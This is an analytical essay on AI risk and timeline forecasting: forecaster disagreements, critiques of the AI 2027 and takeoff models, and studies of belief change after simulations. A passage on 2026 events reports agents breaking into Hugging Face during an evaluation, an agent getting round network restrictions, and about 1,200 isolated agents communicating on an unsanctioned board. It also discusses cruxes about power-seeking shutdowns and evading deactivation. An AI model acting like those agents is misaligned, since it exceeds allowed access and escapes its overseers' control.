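Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was the claim that something would wipe out a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group pointed to what happened to large animals on most continents after humans arrived, and thought it was extraordinary to claim that humans would live safely alongside something smarter than themselves.

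The same contrast appeared in how people reasoned. Teshi, a concerned participant, observed that sceptics multiply the probabilities of the things that must go wrong, while the concerned, like Soares, multiply those of the things that must go right. Three sceptics said their main disagreement with the other group was about the long chain of things that must go wrong.

This explanation has the weakest evidence of the four, mainly the researchers' impressions of the discussion. The pattern of trust in the crux table and the stability of the forecasts also support it. But the participants heard arguments for eight weeks and saw few new facts, so people who disagreed only about facts might not have changed their forecasts either.

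If the explanation is right, shared questions also have limits. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting*, an essay that discusses the institute's method, argues that people who disagree often see the world differently, so their disagreement may not fit a list of conditions someone else wrote. A person who thinks in terms of what has to go right can't express that when the form asks how much one particular event would raise the risk.

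### The conditional trees study

In a second project, from May 2022 to October 2023, the institute asked people to build the list themselves. McCaslin and colleagues worked with 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters, using the interviews already described. Every chain of events ended with the question of whether AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100.

A prediction-market page, *Conditional on the following events*, gives the indicators that came out of the study:

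- AI causes an "administrative disempowerment" before 2030
- revenue from deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, doubles every two years from 2023 to 2030
- someone shuts down an AI system before 2050 because it showed power-seeking behaviour
- AI causes a catastrophe before 2050 and the response is insufficient

A shutdown for power-seeking was also among the sceptics' five best cruxes in the collaboration, so it came up in two separate procedures. Revenue is more surprising, because economic growth by 2030 was useless to both camps as a crux. Revenue probably does better because it measures AI itself, while a country's growth depends on many other things.

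Two of the four indicators run to 2050, well past the deadline in the collaboration. That may be an advantage, since the collaboration's organisers suspected that seven years was too short to learn much about 2100, but it makes the indicators less useful for settling the argument soon. The study also looked for questions whose answers would be informative to a forecaster, and those won't necessarily bring opponents together. Since August 2024, anyone has been able to forecast the four indicators on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, along with the final question conditional on each indicator happening or not happening.

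### Who took part, and who has to prove what?

With 11 people in each camp, a few individuals can change any ranking of the cruxes. The institute's uncertainty analysis found that many cruxes were not reliably better than others. Members of the same camp also disagreed about whether an event should raise or lower their forecasts, so the camps may not hold two distinct sets of views.

To qualify, a sceptic had to put the risk below 1% after a four-month tournament that rewarded persuasion, which excluded anyone the tournament had made more worried than that. This makes the lack of movement less surprising. But the institute also chose people on both sides for being collaborative, which should have made agreement easier.

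Open Philanthropy's role is also open to criticism. It paid for the project and recommended people for the concerned side, and its researchers were to form the panel that decides whether AI "caused" a catastrophe. The reason for the referrals was sound, because critics had complained that nobody in the tournament could make the case for AI risk well. But as a result, the concerned group came largely from one network, which may be why so many of its best cruxes depended on what a few alignment researchers think.

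The design was also lopsided. The sceptics got a reading list and sessions with specialists in AI risk, but the report describes no matching programme of sceptical reading and speakers for the concerned group. That makes sense as a test of whether the sceptics had not heard the arguments, but it was a weaker test of whether the concerned group had spent too long among people who agree with them, particularly as that group put in less than half as many hours as the sceptics.

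Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's forum summary argued about whether the concerned participants really prefer long theoretical arguments. One asked whether they reason that way about everything or only about AI, in which case it might be special pleading. Another thought the preference followed from their position. No one has ever built human-level AI, or a technology that kills everyone, so a sceptic can simply point to history. Someone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, and that takes a longer argument.

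A commenter replied that having the harder case to argue earns no credit, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. They said that failing to persuade smart people with good forecasting records strongly suggests an argument is not good enough. They also thought bias mostly affected the AI safety side. People who work on AI safety may be among the most important in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster loses little by raising a risk estimate from 0.1% to 2%.

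This is a serious argument, but it would be stronger if the forecasters had a record on this sort of question about AI. Superforecasters mostly earned their reputation on events less than two years away, and in one large comparison the average question was open for 214 days. The institute itself warns that there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technology well over many decades. The concerned group can also cite history, since mammal species have gone extinct.

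### What has happened since?

The tournament has begun to supply that record. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of its 172 questions have resolved, on subjects including bioweapons, renewable energy and AI benchmarks. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which covers questions that resolved by mid-2025, found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall.

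On AI alone, the experts seem to have done better than the superforecasters. Longterm Wiki reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the advances in AI that later occurred, while experts had given 24.6%. The wiki relies on machine-written summaries, so these figures need checking against the institute's own. Forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad fit the same pattern. In 2022, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025.

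Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. This weakens the argument that the superforecasters' doubts should settle the matter, at least where those doubts rest on AI progressing slowly. It doesn't affect their other doubts, such as those based on how hard it is to kill everyone. The experts' better record on benchmarks also doesn't show that they are right about extinction.

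Most of the collaboration's cruxes have until the end of 2030, and the events of 2026 bear on several of them.

**Shutdown for power-seeking.** The question is whether developers will try to disable or destroy a system that cost at least $10 million after it shows power-seeking behaviour, which includes hacking on its own initiative. In 2023, the median sceptic gave this 5% and the median concerned participant 30%. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, and OpenAI moved to contain them. In September, it stopped a training run after another agent got round its network restrictions. Containing agents and stopping a run may or may not count as trying to disable a system, but of the informative cruxes, this one looks closest to a yes. Based on their earlier answers, a yes would move the median sceptic's estimate to 0.20% and the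 median concerned participant's to 30%, widening the gap in percentage points.

**METR's three abilities.** METR's August 2026 investigation of the attack found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined in. This is an alarming demonstration of agents escaping their limits together, but it does not amount to a conclusion that a model can copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation, and the question requires all three. The question's wording was disputed from the start. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the forum LessWrong argued that, for a leading model built to run on specialised servers, one of the criteria was much harder than the rest and by human standards would need a team of engineers.

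**Unsolved mathematics.** The question is whether an AI will be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an open Hilbert problem or a Millennium Prize problem. Here the sceptics expected more of AI, giving a 20% chance against the concerned participants' 10%. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the Millennium problems. If mathematicians confirm that it solves the prize problem, the answer is yes, but the forecasts of AI risk would barely change. The median sceptic would be at 0.12% instead of 0.10%, and the median concerned participant at 20% instead of about 24%.

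Deep learning revenue has to grow about elevenfold in seven years to meet the condition in the conditional trees study. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year. That is far faster than the question requires, though Anthropic is only one company.

The forecasts in the collaboration's report end in May 2023, so they show what participants expected to think after events like these, not what they think now. Resolving the sceptics' best crux requires a new survey, because it is about what the tournament's superforecasters will say in 2030. Comparing participants' new estimates with the ones they predicted would also test the crux scores, which depend on people foreseeing their own reactions.

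## Do critics change the numbers or reject the model?

Critics of a published model choose what to challenge, unlike the participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration, who answered questions the organisers had chosen. Three episodes are documented well enough to show what critics chose. A physicist criticised the forecast behind *AI 2027* in detail, a METR researcher experimented with the AI Futures Model when it came out, and Davidson and Epoch AI invited experts to review their models. In all three, people changed numbers mostly to find out how the model behaved, and when they disagreed with it, they usually objected to the equations.

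### A curve that ends in 45 months

Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic published the timelines model for *AI 2027* in April 2025. It estimates when a superhuman coder will arrive, meaning an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a human. The simpler of its two methods resembles the toy model, with some additions:

1. Start from a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability, and assume that the next doubling takes about 4.5 months.
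2. Choose how the doubling time will change. Each forecaster gave about a 40% chance that it stays constant and about a 40% chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.
3. Count the time until the horizon reaches a target, which Lifland set at ten years and Jurkovic at a month and a half.
4. Add a few months for the AI to become cheap enough.
5. Shorten the wait, because AI will speed up the research that improves it.

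If doublings shrink by 10% each time, then

`time for n doublings = 4.5 months × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1`

This total never exceeds 45 months, however many doublings the target requires, so the starting horizon hardly matters. The table shows how long it takes to reach Lifland's target, counted as 20,000 working hours, before the adjustments in steps 4 and 5.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% quicker |
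|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 1 second | 26 | 9.8 years | 3.5 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52 | 19.5 years | 3.7 years |

The physicist titotal worked out the formula in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* and credits a Reddit user, mambo-12345, with the experiment that prompted it. The user changed the starting horizon in the published simulation to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035. The change made little difference in runs where each doubling took less time than the last, but the other runs needed about 36 extra doublings, which made the median later. So it is only partly true that the starting point didn't affect the model's forecast.

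The user tested the model's structure by assuming that AI systems fail at tasks longer than 15 nanoseconds, which nobody believes. The user needed the code to do this, because no sensible playground would offer that setting.

### Reasonable numbers on a doubtful curve

Titotal also fitted the shrinking-doublings curve to METR's data and got a first doubling time of 4.6 months, with each doubling 8.4% quicker than the last. The makers had used 4.5 months and 10%, which were reasonable numbers for that curve, though they had not explained the 10%. But another faster-than-exponential curve, also with three adjustable numbers, fits the same 11 data points about equally well. By 2030 the first curve reaches an infinite horizon, while the second reaches a horizon of a few months. Someone who could only adjust the makers' two numbers would not discover how much the forecast depends on the choice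 of curve.

Step 5 also has a problem. It applies to every run, so the "constant" doubling time doesn't stay constant. The model multiplies the speed of software progress by a factor that climbs from about 1.1 today to a much higher value when the superhuman coder arrives, then averages the result with 1, because AI does not speed up the growth of computing power. When Titotal ran the formula back to 2022, it implied that progress that year was only about 0.6 times the reference speed, which would make progress in 2025 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that chatbots and coding assistants had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. The formula would match that estimate only if a superhuman coder sped up research just 1.17-fold, which would remove most of the feedback the model was meant to represent.

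To show how much the choice of curve matters, titotal drew six curves and gave each a plausible justification and an excuse for the data points it misses.

| Story about the time horizon | Reaches Jurkovic's target | Reaches Lifland's target |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| The *AI 2027* model with shrinking doublings and Jurkovic's values | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
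| The fast pace of 2024–25 continues unchanged | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| The alternative curve that fits all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off at ten hours | never | never |

The first two stories already look wrong about superhuman coders. In August 2026 Kokotajlo still put the less demanding Automated Coder in 2028.

Titotal endorses none of the six and declined to publish a forecast, arguing that a precise date would only encourage overconfidence. Titotal recommends plans that work under extreme uncertainty. Users can't express that position in a playground, because it returns a date whatever they enter.

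### Faults that only the code revealed

Lifland and Jurkovic preferred their second method, which starts from the date when AI matches the best human score on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. It then extends the time horizon to a lower target and adds time for several other gaps, such as handling larger codebases.

The write-up fits an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores and gives an 80% range for that date of early 2026 to early 2027. Titotal found that the code doesn't use the fitted curve and instead takes the date as an input. Lifland had entered September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic had entered August 2025 to November 2026. Lifland said that the fit had informed these estimates, and agreed to correct the description. Titotal's critique originally called the write-up false, but the write-up did list the forecasters' own ranges in a table. Titotal corrected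 this and apologised, but maintained that most readers would have got the wrong impression.

The fitted curve also needed a ceiling. The best human score is about 1.5, and the makers assumed that AI would level off at 2.0. They reported that ceilings between 1.75 and 2.25 gave much the same forecast. All of those ceilings are above the best human score, so AI was certain to reach it in the model. The makers did not test a ceiling below that score, such as 1.4, with which AI would never reach it.

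The last fault was in a chart on the *AI 2027* website that showed a steep curve of AI progress. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, who wrote the scenario's text, shared versions of the chart with new results that seemed to fit the curve. The caption said that each doubling was 15% easier than the last, but the code used 10%. After titotal asked about the curve for several weeks, Lifland confirmed that the model had not produced it and that he had meant it only as a rough illustration. He then wrote code to plot the simulated runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, and agreed that the published curve did not represent them.

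### How the makers replied

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it came out and promised several corrections. He also withdrew one argument for shrinking doublings, that companies now release models sooner after training them. Titotal had pointed out that shorter delays make recent progress look faster than it is. The makers paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding the mistakes, but they still considered a superhuman coder by 2027 a serious possibility.

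The makers put a revised model on the site in June, after titotal had written most of the critique. It allows for uncertainty in the 10% figure, and its dates are about two years later, with a median of 2030 for the preferred method. But it also raises from about 40% to about 90% the chance that doubling times will start to shrink at some point, with a delayed start in many runs. The makers had therefore become more committed to the accelerating curve, even though they were less certain of the 10% figure. Titotal saw no reason for the delay. If progress is still exponential until the shrinking begins, the recent speed-up in METR's data cannot be evidence for the shrinking.

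Kokotajlo later nearly agreed about that evidence. In December 2025 he wrote that the speed-up was probably not a sign that each doubling takes less time than the last, since other benchmarks had sped up too and companies had recently expanded a form of training that they could not keep expanding at the same rate. He kept the curve because of his theoretical argument about infinite horizons. Titotal had already rejected that argument, saying that an AI able to do a task of a thousand working years would be extraordinarily powerful even if its horizon were finite.

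The exchange also showed that the forecast had depended little on the model. According to Kokotajlo, the scenario's date came from his own median at the time, which he based on general arguments about scaling and a crude early version of the second method. He moved that median to 2028 before publication, but too late to rewrite the story. The makers mostly used the finished model as a check, and would have changed the scenario if the model had made 2027 look implausible. Lifland estimated that the timelines model got about 5% as much effort as the scenario. Many people commented on drafts of the scenario, but almost none looked at the write-up of the model, and nobody raised the problems that titotal found.

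Oliver Habryka, who helped produce *AI 2027*, compared the timelines model to a rough calculation in the middle of a blog post and wanted critics to argue with the scenario instead. Another reader replied that people outside AI research were astonished to learn that the models had not generated the scenario. Both points are fair. Most of titotal's objections were correct or at least reasonable, and they were good reasons to trust the model less. They had less effect on the makers' dates because the makers had other reasons for those dates that were not in the code.

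### One slider and three ways to test it

When the AI Futures Model came out, METR's Thomas Kwa commented that he found its many parameters overwhelming and had to trust whoever had estimated them. He couldn't find all the equations in one place, so he had asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to collect them.

He then tried the slider that sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon gets. At 0.90, each doubling takes 10% less effective compute than the last, and at 1.00 they all take the same. Moving the slider from 0.90 to 1.00 lengthened the time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence from 2.7 years to more than four. This puzzled Kwa, because the description implied that the time horizon mattered only until the Automated Coder arrived.

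One of the makers suggested that the slider affected takeoff only by delaying it to a period when compute grows more slowly. If so, any other slider that caused the same delay should give a takeoff of the same length. He tested this with three runs. Two, described earlier, used different sliders to delay the Automated Coder to about the start of 2040, and both gave a takeoff of four years and two months. The third combined the highest possible target for an Automated Coder with smaller changes to the other two sliders, and gave a takeoff of four years and three months starting in August 2040.

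The results matched his prediction, but he then thought of a second effect that would also have produced them. All three sliders change how much compute an Automated Coder requires, which also changes how steeply automation rises. He guessed that slower compute growth mattered more and said separating the two effects would take further work.

The sliders are best at settling disagreements about how the model behaves. Two people who had such a disagreement settled most of it by trying a few settings, without either reading code. But neither had to change any belief about AI.

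Kwa's remaining doubts came out after he had spent about an hour with two of the makers at their office. Almost all of them concerned the structure:

- Is the time horizon a sound way to estimate effective compute, given the large uncertainty about its trend?
- Does AI-written code replace human work, or does much of it add low-value work that nobody would otherwise have done?
- Are coding and research taste separate skills, or two ends of one range from small tasks to large ones?
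- Does averaging the taste of all researchers undervalue the best ones, who set the direction for everybody else?
- Would a superhuman researcher find ways to run experiments with less compute, which the formula for experiments does not allow?

Sliders change the strength of some of these effects, but not the form the makers chose for them. Kwa wanted measurements of research taste instead of another setting for it. He said somebody needed to do the experiments, which were now possible, and that he and a colleague were thinking about them. P-Zero Research has since run tests of this kind.

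The makers accepted some of the criticism at once. One said he would have liked to estimate the requirement for an Automated Coder in other ways but had run out of time before the launch. The August update added two more ways to estimate it.

### The critic's own model

In February 2026, Kwa published his eight-parameter model on METR's website instead of setting the sliders to values he believed and publishing the result. His model leaves out the time horizon, and therefore the slider he had been testing.

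In his model, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, f, rises along an S-curve as effective compute grows. People do only the remaining tasks, so

`speed-up of human labour = 1 / (1 − f)`

If AI can do half of the tasks, each researcher's labour goes twice as far, and if it can do 99%, a hundred times as far. But extra labour has strongly diminishing returns. With an exponent of 0.2, within Kwa's range, a hundredfold increase in labour speeds up research only about 2.5-fold.

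The dates depend mainly on the steepness of the S-curve. Kwa measures it by how much effective compute must grow to raise the automated share of tasks from 50% to 73%, and assumes between 4.5-fold and 67-fold. Each such step multiplies the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks by 2.7. He also assumes that AI could do between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026. Going from the middle of that range to 99% takes about 5.1 steps. Software efficiency is growing 5-fold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. If that pace never changed, the dates would be as follows.

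| Growth in effective compute per step | Time per step | AI can do 99% of research tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | 7 months | early 2029 |
| 17-fold (middle of the range) | 13 months | autumn 2031 |
| 67-fold | 20 months | mid-2034 |

The full model slows the growth of compute after 2029, makes ideas harder to find, and lets automation speed up research. Together these move the median to 2032. But even the slowest value in the table gives a date in the mid-2030s. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or somebody slowed it.

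One of the AI Futures modelers replied that Kwa's model seemed implausibly confident that 99% automation would come before 2040. This was odd, because Kwa had chosen several conservative assumptions and the AI Futures Project is known for its early dates. The table helps explain the criticism. Kwa removed a parameter he found impossible to estimate, which was also the easiest way for users to express doubt about the whole trend. This partly explains his narrower range. He might answer, also reasonably, that including a parameter nobody can estimate only makes the range look more informative than it is.

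The modeler also doubted that measurements of coding uplift would narrow the forecast as much as Kwa claimed. After talking, the two agreed that using uplift directly could plausibly be better by the end of 2026, and the August update switched to doing so. Kwa had argued for the change by building an alternative and talking to the makers, because no setting in the playground let him replace the time horizon.

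### Who entered a different number and kept it?

The clearest example is a reader who moved the slider to 1.00 because METR's trend did not seem to be accelerating. With that setting, the model's date for the Automated Coder was 2042. The reader wrote to titotal, hoping for a new critique.

The slider that gives 2042 controls the curve titotal had criticized, but titotal had little enthusiasm for revisiting the model and first asked for some proof that it fitted real data. According to titotal, METR's simple exponential had held up for nearly a year, while the faster curve from *AI 2027* had not. Another reader thought the difference between three years and seven mattered less than whether a long time horizon means that transformative AI is near at all. No version of the model can address that doubt, because the model assumes that some horizon, or some other measurable threshold, corresponds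 to full automation of coding.

Kokotajlo tried a similar change to his own forecast. With a constant doubling time and his other settings, the Automated Coder moved to 2034. When he also used the recent doubling time of about four months, it moved back to 2030. Both he and the reader assumed a constant doubling time, so the eight years between his 2034 and the reader's 2042 come from the other parameters. A user who changes one slider and accepts the rest is still mostly using someone else's assumptions.

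None of these results became a rival forecast in the way that Kwa's model did. The reader's date appeared in one comment, and Kokotajlo mentioned his alternatives but used neither for his median. John Crox's update of Davidson's model comes closer, but Crox replaced old measurements with newer ones more to keep the model current than to argue against it.

### Reviewers who had been invited to disagree

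In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer read Davidson's summaries closely and used the playground, which cleared up some confusion left by the opening pages. The reviewer considered the report close to the best that this kind of analysis could achieve, but compared the exercise to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or aircraft. The reviewer also warned that the model's equations could be "completely off".

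Some of the objections concern parameter values, and the most serious is about the gap between the compute needed to automate 20% of cognitive tasks and the compute needed to automate all of them. The reviewer pictures a landscape in which each area is a kind of work, its size is what people earn from it, and its height is how hard it is for AI compared with people. The gap is the difference in height between the lowest and highest points. AI's progress from beginner to champion at Go is weak evidence about that difference because Go is a single spot on the landscape. Brain comparisons give only a minimum, since they leave out the possibility that AI finds some work far harder than people do. Davidson averaged several such minimums when he should have taken the largest. Language benchmarks alone suggest a gap of more than four orders of magnitude, and tasks that AI learns by trial and error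 might add four more.

The model had an option that lets developers use more compute at runtime to make up for a smaller training run. It was off by default, and the reviewer also objected to this, wanting it on because the results were so sensitive to it.

The objection to the definition of effective compute goes deeper. Davidson multiplies hardware by software, so a better algorithm is worth the same factor at every scale. The reviewer cites results for two designs of language model, the older LSTM and the transformer that replaced it, in which the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. To match a transformer, an LSTM needs compute that rises as the 1.18 power of the transformer's. Davidson's model has to cover twelve orders of magnitude between the training runs of the time and AGI, and over that distance the extra advantage comes to

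`(10^12)^0.18 ≈ 150`

Three such breakthroughs would make effective compute several million times larger than the model predicts. A user could approximate this by raising the rate of software progress, but the right rate would depend on the size of the training run, and the slider does not let the rate vary that way.

The reviewer's two kinds of objection push the forecast in opposite directions. The reviewer would choose a wider gap than Davidson did, which makes takeoff slower in the model. But the reviewer also expected takeoff to be much faster and sooner than Davidson did, because some new trick, perhaps a way of making models reason step by step, might bring it about within a few years. If the reviewer had entered the wider gap in the playground and published the result, it would have shown a slower takeoff than Davidson's, when the reviewer expected a faster one.

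Davidson also accounts for factors the equations leave out. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he estimates that using spare computing power to boost weaker systems, through methods such as step-by-step reasoning, could bring AGI forward by about five years if AGI needs as much training compute as he expects. He also thinks that, if AGI is safe, going from automating 20% of economic tasks to 95% will take about ten years in practice, although AI will be able to do so in about three. The reviewer had argued that a smaller gap is a poor way to represent delays like these, because a delay that never shrinks to zero would rule out the runaway growth that some settings produce.

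Some reviews pointed towards faster progress, but Trent Kannegieter studied Davidson's report and wrote his own, which gave five arguments for dates later than Davidson's median. He published it with Davidson's encouragement.

The economist Ben Golub's review of GATE, which Epoch AI published, is warmer and just as structural. He admired the way the model distinguishes better chips, which help only the new machines that contain them, from better software, which improves every machine at once. His one real disagreement was with the idea that an economy builds up a stock of "digital workers". A running copy of an AI model can stop and start at any moment, so what accumulates is the software and the equipment. His other concerns were about what the model leaves out:

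- The parameter ρ, which sets how far the remaining human tasks hold back output, never changes. In reality, an AI that now does routine work for experienced staff might later supervise or replace them, and Golub thought that this could change many of the results.
- A single planner decides how much to invest, so the model says little about taxes, subsidies or companies racing for a monopoly.
- New kinds of work may appear as AI takes over the old ones.
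- The trade-off between training and running an AI is hard to interpret, because the largest models usually cost more per word of output and the paper doesn't explain why they might need less compute per task.

The review proposes no new value for any of GATE's 35 parameters. But Golub did not think these objections made the equations a mistake. Macroeconomic modeling of AI has to start somewhere, he wrote, and specific equations give people "a starting point to argue about".

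One of Golub's suggestions did become a setting. He recommended adding what economists call wedges, which separate an investment's value to its owner from its value to everyone. GATE has an optional wedge for research, but it covers only benefits that spill over to competitors. Golub also pointed out that companies ignore the harm AI might do, in which case slower development could be better for society, and GATE has no component for that harm.

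### When makers replace each other's models

Modelers treat each other's work in much the same way. Davidson rebuilt Cotra's model, and the AI Futures Project used a simplified version of Davidson's for an early draft of *AI 2027*, then built its own model. The AI Futures Project dropped the brain-based estimates behind Davidson's model and GATE because it thought benchmark trends were now better evidence. It also prefers to measure improvement in research taste, whereas Davidson's later work on takeoff measures improvement in algorithms.

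The project's account of how its forecast changed after *AI 2027* shows what a user could have achieved by changing the old model's inputs. With median settings and shrinking doubling times, the old time-horizon method predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the new model predicts December 2031. The makers give a rough breakdown of this five-year difference.

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
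| New estimates of the parameters | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | 1 year |

A critic with the right opinions could have obtained the first year by entering new values and the second by replacing the projections, but the other three years required different equations. The old model assumed that software progress never gets harder, which its makers had not realised, and it had a bug in how the speed-up from AI rises over time. Titotal had criticised the same part of the model six months earlier by running it backwards, but that test did not reveal either fault.

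Public code made such a test possible, and when Epoch AI launched the playground, it also invited users of the Full Takeoff Model to report problems in the model's repository. But to find a fault this way, a critic must be able to read the code and have weeks to spare. Titotal had both and still described most of the work as trying to understand what the model did.

Several critics most wanted to see the models compared with events, which changing sliders or code cannot do. Davidson's reviewer suggested starting his model in 2012 to see whether it predicted the following ten years, and listing its earliest surprising predictions so that readers could check them by about 2027. Kwa doubted that he could test his own model on past years, because it predicts the effect of AI doing research, and AI did almost none of the research before 2025. METR's revised tests showed a faster trend in the time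 horizon, but they have not settled the dispute about the trend's shape, because a faster constant pace and an accelerating pace look almost the same over so few measurements.

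## Do people change their minds after using an interactive model?

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of an AI takeoff or AI risk playground. Such a test would randomly assign people to use the playground or read a report with the same content, and measure their beliefs before and after. The existing evidence is indirect and comes from a talk about AI risk, climate simulators, and experiments on how people treat unwelcome or suggested numbers. Climate simulators have by far the longest record. MIT Sloan's *En-ROADS and C-ROADS in the Literature* (2026) lists 74 works that evaluate or use those two simulators.

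### An hour about AI risk at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a March 2026 event at Harvard where they were the moderator and the speaker. Nate Soares, who put the risk above 77% in his review of Carlsmith, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who works in Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

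Before and after the event, people picked one of seven bands for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies face little outside interference. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys. Their average estimate, using the midpoint of each band, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people stayed in the same band, 29 moved up and six moved down.

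| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Moved up | Stayed | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

Estimates before the event did not differ significantly with exposure, so a higher starting point does not explain why the well-read didn't change their estimates. Only two experts moved, both downward. If each had been equally likely to move up or down, both would have moved down a quarter of the time. The bands are also wide, so someone who went from 41% to 59% counts as unchanged.

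Without a control group, nobody can separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of being in the room with a persuasive speaker. Kestin and Soares mention that risk, though they think anonymous answers reduced it. Newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole sample. The counterarguments came from a moderator, not from an opponent defending his own view, so I would not take that increase as a sign that newcomers had learned how strong the case is.

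Informed people also changed their minds little in other studies. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) had people with a master's-level understanding of machine learning or at least a year of relevant work rate statements about AI before and after a short reading. None of the readings changed their beliefs significantly. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration barely changed their views either. People willing to work through a 33-parameter model are probably more like these participants than like the newcomers at Harvard.

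### Negotiating the climate for an afternoon

World Climate is a role-play in which participants form six delegations to the United Nations climate talks and bargain over emissions. The organiser enters their pledges into C-ROADS, a simulator that shows the resulting warming in about a second. In its makers' experience, the first round always misses the goal of keeping warming below 2°C, often ending near 3.3°C. Participants ask why, then renegotiate and rerun the model. They can also change scientific assumptions, such as how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide.

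Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues surveyed people before and after 39 sessions in eight countries (*Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*, 2018). Of the 2,042 participants, 42% gave a usable pair of surveys. The table shows average scores on scales from 0 to 1. The effect size is the change divided by the spread of people's answers. By the usual convention, 0.3 is small and 0.5 is medium.

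| Measure | All, before | All, after | Effect size | US opponents of regulation, before | US opponents of regulation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that humans cause climate change | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Understands how carbon dioxide builds up | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Feels urgency | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Feels hope | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
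| Intends to act | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

The second row is the most encouraging for people who build AI models. Carbon dioxide in the air keeps rising for as long as emissions exceed what forests and oceans absorb, just as a bath keeps filling while the tap runs faster than the drain. Many people believe instead that it stops rising once emissions stop rising. A model can teach this kind of point well, because the surprising result follows from the model's structure and users can reproduce it whenever they like. Half the participants still got it wrong afterwards.

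The last two columns bear on whether sceptics change their minds. Americans who opposed government regulation of markets started out less convinced and less worried than those who favoured it, and they gained at least as much. On the human cause of climate change, the gap between the two groups shrank from 21 points to 9. Rooney-Varga and colleagues report that no significant difference in knowledge, urgency or intent remained after the session, but this overstates the result. Because they ran 104 statistical tests, they called a difference significant only if its p-value was below about 0.0005. This protects against false discoveries, but it also makes it easy to conclude that a gap has closed. The remaining gap in urgency had a p-value of 0.004, which most researchers would treat as a real difference.

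These opponents of regulation were also mild sceptics at most, since nearly two thirds of them already accepted that humans cause climate change. The sceptics in the AI collaboration began with views much further from the other side's.

There was no control group either, and part of the gain may be regression to the mean. The third of participants who felt least urgency at the start rose from 0.59 to 0.69, while the third who felt most slipped from 0.88 to 0.87. Rooney-Varga and colleagues attribute this difference to the lack of room at the top of the scale. But people whose first answer happens to be unusually low tend to answer higher the next time, whatever happens in between, and people whose first answer is unusually high tend to answer lower. If chance raised the low group as much as it lowered the high group, the exercise itself would account for a rise of about 0.045 in each, less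 than half of the low group's apparent gain.

The survey also found that people whose sense of urgency or hope grew were more likely to say that they intended to act and wanted to learn more, whereas gains in knowledge had no significant link with either. Rooney-Varga and colleagues think the social side mattered, because participants spent most of the session talking to each other. Someone using a model alone would not have those conversations.

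### Leaders and En-ROADS

En-ROADS, a later simulator from the same makers, has sliders for policies such as carbon prices and energy subsidies. Rooney-Varga, Cheney and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive simulation with En-ROADS spurs climate action among decision-makers*, studied 949 participants in 37 workshops and role-plays. According to UMass Lowell, the people reached included members of Congress, mayors and company executives. About 290 participants, or 31%, completed matching surveys, and the researchers interviewed 42.

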